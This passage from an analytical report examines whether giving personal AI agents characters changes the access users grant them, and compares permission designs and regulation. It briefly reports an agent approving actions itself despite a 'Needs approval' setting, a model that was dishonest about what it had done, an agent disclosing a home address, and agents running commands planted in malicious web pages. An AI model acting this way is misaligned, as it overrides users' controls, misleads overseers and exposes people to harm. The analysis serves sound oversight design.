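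Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's enterprise products, makes the strongest case for the format. Codex could already do much of what a dot does, but it took more work. At a conference covered by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*, Embiricos explained that the team found the agent became intuitive once they presented it as one entity in one conversation. A single conversation also makes correction easy, because the user can object in ordinary words and the agent can change course. But an agent called "file agent" could also keep everything in one conversation, so this argument supports continuity more than it supports presenting the agent as a character.

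Meta launched Muse with little personality and then added Jolly, a fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks. In a Vogue Business survey cited by Sataua, 72% of respondents would not share card details with an AI agent. If some of that caution is excessive, a friendly face might reduce it, but it would also make people less cautious about an unreliable agent. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people may infer from a cute character that the agent is safe. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Lee (2026) in *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety*, described the aim as making assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy". Character design can make an agent approachable and distinct, but its trustworthiness depends on its error rate and its controls.

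There is better evidence that human-like presentation increases use than that it increases trust. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot but did not entrust it with more points. More messages could mean more corrections, although participants only chatted about everyday subjects.

### A plain tool

Taking away the agent's name, face and opinions removes one possible cause, large or small, of the agent getting more access than it needs. If users don't miss the character, the maker loses nothing.

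Some evidence suggests that many users wouldn't miss the character. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human-like the tone of chatbot replies was in datasets of people's preferences, and reports that people preferred less human-like replies in many contexts. That finding concerns wording, and someone who likes a dry reply may still like a plush toy on the screen. Many Office users also found Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, annoying, but mostly because it interrupted them. However, the extra messages that people sent to the more human-like chatbot suggest that some users would miss the character. Neither preferences nor message counts show what access people would grant an agent.

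A plain agent is also hard to build. Most people rated a chatbot as at least somewhat human-like even when its developers had told it not to claim human characteristics. Even with a plain agent, users may not be careful. Claude Code has little character, but most of its testers approved a dangerous command.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft to run its AI division, objects more broadly to AI that seems to be a person. *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025) argues that whether AI can be conscious is a distraction for now, because the illusion of consciousness is enough to make people campaign for AI rights. Suleyman therefore proposes that AI be designed to present itself only as an AI, and never to claim that it feels jealousy or guilt, suffers, or wants a life of its own (reproduced in Willison, 2025). *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman,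 2026) adds that a system which believes it may be conscious and have rights may well be impossible to control.

This is a forecast about much more capable systems, and it concerns personhood more than personality. Suleyman's rule would exclude much of OpenClaw's template, which calls the personality file the agent's "soul" and tells the agent it is becoming someone. It wouldn't obviously exclude Puck or Jolly, which look like toys and needn't claim feelings. Microsoft itself gave its Copilot assistant an animated face, which Siegler considers a failure.

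The argument does bear on revoking permissions. A user who believes that an agent named Samantha would mind losing access to the calendar may put off revoking it. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. The maker could address the problem by dropping claims that the agent has an inner life, while keeping its name.

### An identity for the records

Anyone who runs several agents needs to know which of them did what. Each agent needs its own account and credentials for this, but it doesn't need to be presented as a character.

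Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes a system for using Claude in Slack, a workplace chat program. An assistant used by one person usually works through that person's accounts. In a shared channel, several people give Claude work and no single person's permissions are the right ones, so Claude has its own account in each system it uses. An administrator decides what Claude can access from each channel. In the legal team's channel, for example, Claude can't read code unless the administrator has granted that access.

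Giving an agent its own credentials makes its actions easier to trace and its access easier to revoke. Anthropic logs every network call that Claude makes with these credentials, and the connected systems record the actions under Claude's own account. Revoking the identity ends Claude's access everywhere. When a personal agent signs in as its user instead, its emails can later be indistinguishable from the user's.

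The arrangement also lets people get around limits on their own access. Someone who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual, and administrators can set a channel's access to match that of its least privileged member. The company says that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant generous access from the start, but it also recommends beginning with a few channels, reading the log and adding one grant at a time. Only the slower approach lets a team review what the agent has done before giving it more access.

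An individual can do something similar. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini with its own email address and password account, "as if it were a new hire". Thinking of the agent as a person led this user to grant it less access. OpenAI also lists agent identity among its measures for running persistent agents, alongside sandboxing and automatic review.

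There is almost no evidence about how an agent's identity affects the access users grant it. The closest is the experiment in which "David" and "bot#156" seemed equally human-like and earned similar trust, which suggests that a functional name alone would have little effect on access. An identity and a character can also go together, as in "Claude", which is both a human first name and the name of an account.

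### A character in the chat and neutral permission screens

A maker can keep the character but have the operating system handle permission requests. For example, the user might chat with a character called Samantha, but when the agent needs access to a folder, the operating system opens its own window showing the program's name, the folder and the requested action. Macs already do something similar when an app first tries to open the Downloads folder.

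This measure applies only when a character could do damage, and leaves the pleasant conversation alone. Its main advantage may be accuracy more than tone, because the agent can't describe a permanent deletion as "a bit of tidying" if the system composes the description from the command itself. OpenAI shelved a model partly because it wasn't always honest about what it had done, so an independent description has some value even for users who feel nothing for their agents.

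A neutral permission window can fail in several ways. The user may have decided before it appears, especially if Samantha has just written, "A box will pop up, so press Allow." The operating system may detect that a program is requesting the Downloads folder but have no information about why, or about which files there have no other copy. On a Mac, the answer also covers later access to the folder, so a neutral window can still lead to broad, lasting permission. People also learn to ignore a window that always looks the same, as the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment did. The layout can change while the wording stays neutral, and the window can include an impersonal statement of doubt such as "These files may not be duplicates".

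The case for keeping the character out of permission requests therefore rests on theory and on experiments about other warnings. When an agent with hardly any character asked Yan's participants about each action, they still approved 40% of its overreach. Neutral screens can at most prevent any additional approvals that a character causes.

### Roles with fixed permissions

A role such as "chief of staff" suggests competence the agent may not have. A maker could instead use the role to show the user what the agent can access. Zo Computer, whose assistant works with a user's files in the cloud, comes close to this. Its *Personas* page describes a persona as a character with its own style and permissions, and users can switch between personas or assign one to each chat app. The presets range from "All access" to "Chat only", with "Workspace" (files and the web, but no shell or messages) and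 "Read only" in between.

When a persona lacks permission for a tool, the software removes the tool from the conversation. The model can't use the tool or ask the user for access, so the user has no request to approve out of habit. A user who has set up a "research assistant" as read-only can also learn to associate that character with safety, and with good reason, since the software prevents it from changing files. Using characters this way could help users match their trust in an agent to what it can do.

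But the label may not be accurate, because a user can give a persona called "librarian" access to everything. The permissions are also coarse. One covers creating and editing files, and the list has no option to limit access to a single folder or to control deletion separately. A persona that can edit downloads can therefore apparently edit tax returns too. Another permission lets a persona edit personas and rules, presumably including its own.

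Bundling also has a drawback. A "travel agent" role might combine the calendar with the cloud drive, which Wu's participants were much less willing to share than the calendar. Zo offers this design to customers, but its documentation includes no test of whether the presets lead people to grant less access or to understand more.

### Limits that hold whatever the user feels

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that OpenClaw and similar agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted inputs, autonomous action, added extensions and privileged access in a single loop. An agent that reads a malicious web page can then run a command the page contains. This weakness doesn't come from the agent's character, so removing the character would not fix it.

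Technical limits reduce the chance of harm or its cost:

- **Sandboxes** restrict what the agent can reach. Each dot has its own cloud computer, so a mistaken command there leaves the user's laptop alone.
- **Narrow, expiring access** restricts how much is open and for how long. A one-hour grant for a weekly tidy leaves a folder open for 52 hours a year instead of 8,760.
- **Previews** show the user an action before it happens. Muse displays the total of a purchase for approval before payment.
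- **Undo** allows recovery afterwards, for instance by holding deleted files for a month.

None of these controls prevents every kind of harm. Access that expires after an hour doesn't prevent a mistake within that hour, and an undo button can't reverse a disclosure. In September 2026, the Guardian reported that Muse had given out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Muse runs on an isolated virtual machine, but isolation doesn't prevent a disclosure when the agent has the information and a way to send it. Xcelcor reports that the 1Password connection hides a user's password from the model that runs a dot, but the dot can still act on the account once it has signed in.

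*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. It looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules precise enough to have only one meaning, and deterministic enforcement. Enforcement is deterministic when ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time, whereas a language model might let something through.

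None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. Twelve keep the user's work low, eleven have a formal basis for their rules, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. The three are hard to combine. A rule such as "don't touch anything important" is quick to write, but enforcing it depends on a model's guess about what counts as important. "Never delete a file from ~/Documents" is precise and enforceable, but the user has to know which folders matter and write a rule for each. Only six systems clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

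Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by setting permissions and watching what happened.

| Agent | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft |
| Claude Cowork | The app offered no way to revoke access to a folder; old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
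| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could set no permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail freely |
| Codex | Automatic review was off by default; once on, it covered every tool in the session |

These agents mostly made users choose between answering constant questions and relying on a reviewing model they could hardly control. The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling, because a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably have expected a question every time. These products change quickly, so some of the faults may have been fixed since. Two experts inspected the controls for the survey, so it doesn't show how ordinary users would manage them.

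### One downloads folder

Suppose a user asks Samantha to tidy a downloads folder. It holds 150 old installers and duplicates that nobody needs, and the only copy of a scanned lease, scan_0412.pdf. The agent mistakes the lease for junk.

If the agent has a full character and no other control, the user can supervise it only through the chat. Samantha's personality file contains the line "I ask before deleting". ClawDocs, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, warns that the model usually follows such a line but that nothing enforces it. By default, OpenClaw also cuts off the file after the first 20,000 characters. If Samantha does ask, the question may be "I found 151 old files you don't need. Shall I clear them out?" The lease may survive if the user replies "Yes, but keep anything official", but it is lost if the user replies "Yes, thanks!" If Samantha doesn't ask, the user may first learn of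 the deletion from a friendly summary.

With a neutral permission screen, the conversation is the same until the agent issues the command. A window then opens with the words "File agent: permanently delete 151 files in Downloads", a button to view the list, and the choice to allow or refuse. The user now learns that the deletion is permanent, which Samantha hadn't mentioned. But the lease has an uninformative name and is listed with 150 files that are junk, so the screen helps a user who opens the list and checks it carefully, but not one who is late for a train.

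With technical limits, the agent can access only the downloads folder, for one hour, and the software moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The preview lists files with no other copy first. A user who approves all 151 deletions without reading them can still recover the lease if they notice it's missing before the holding period ends.

The length of that period matters a good deal. Suppose the user would notice half of all wrongly deleted files within two weeks, half of the remainder in the next two, and so on. Holding deleted files for 30 days would let the user recover 77% of them, and holding them for 90 days would raise that to 99%. If a bad deletion costs 300 euros and happens once in 50 tasks, the expected loss falls from 6 euros per task to 1.36 euros with 30 days and about 7 cents with 90. The task is worth 2 euros, so either period is enough to justify access.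 These figures are invented, and some files may go unmissed for much longer, such as a lease that the tenant doesn't need until moving out, but disk space is cheap enough to hold deleted files for longer too.

The user's fondness for Samantha matters less with each step. In the chat, it can affect the whole outcome, while with the neutral screen it can affect how closely the user reads. With the holding folder, it matters mainly if it leads the user to extend the hour, add other folders or switch the holding folder off.

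### EU and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule applies to personal agents, but a labelled creature inside ChatGPT easily meets it. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but an ordinary mascot is unlikely to fall under this ban.

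China's rules on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration first published in draft in December 2025, are aimed at services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. A companion called Samantha that also manages files would fit that description better than an agent that only sorts invoices. Emotional dependence was one of the main risks the draft addressed, and one measure was a reminder to users after two hours of continuous use. Neither set of rules specifies how much access an agent with a character may request.

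### Tested designs and proposals

Researchers have tested parts of these designs with users, but seldom the designs themselves.

| Design | Nearest test with users | Not settled by that test |
|---|---|---|
| Full character | Trust ratings and a trust game with human-like chatbots | Access to files or commands |
| Plain tool | The plain versions in the same experiments | Whether users grant a plain agent less |
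| Functional identity | "David" against "bot#156" | Effects of separate accounts and logs |
| Character with neutral screens | Changing and unchanging app warnings | The combination with a character |
| Roles with fixed permissions | Data-sharing choices by type of task | Whether users understand the presets |
| Technical limits | Approvals and standing rules in a simulated day | Expiring access and undo with real files |

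Technical limits require less evidence about psychology than the other designs do. A sandbox that keeps the agent out of a folder works the same way for every user, and engineers can test it without recruiting participants. User tests are still necessary to find out whether people keep the limits switched on.

### Who sets the limits

Strong limits on an agent's access make presenting it as a character nearly harmless, but only while they stay in place, and users often decide whether they do. Xcelcor advises users to review four settings before they approve a dot's login to a website: the sites it can open, the linked password manager, its memory, and the use of its work for training. A new user has to do this with little experience of the agent, perhaps just after choosing a hat for its character. 1Password objects to the same pattern, in which agents get the consent screen and one-time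 approval used for ordinary apps.

A character's effect on whether users keep an agent's limits on can matter more than a larger effect on how carefully they approve its actions later. Suppose an agent causes an expected loss of 5 euros a year with its limits on and 100 euros with them off, and that 10% of users switch them off. The average loss is 14.50 euros. If a character makes users approve more carelessly and raises the loss under the limits by a quarter, the average rises by about 1.13 euros. If it instead leads 15% of users to switch the limits off, the average rises by 4.75 euros, about four times as much. These figures are again invented, but many Claude Code users have written very broad standing rules, which suggests that the danger is real.

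So the decision partly moves to set-up, but the maker can change who makes it and when. In Claude Tag, an administrator sets the limits for shared channels, and the administrator needn't be the person who chats with Claude all day. A personal agent has no administrator, so its maker has to set cautious defaults. The maker can also fix some limits outright, as OpenAI does by letting a dot work on only one Mac at a time, though Voorhees found that irritating.

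A maker could also design the set-up screens to ask, in plain terms, which folders and accounts the agent may use before introducing the character. If the user later asked to widen that access, the change could take effect after a day, while a request to narrow it would take effect at once. A user who gave the character access to the whole disk while in a good mood would then have a day to reconsider.
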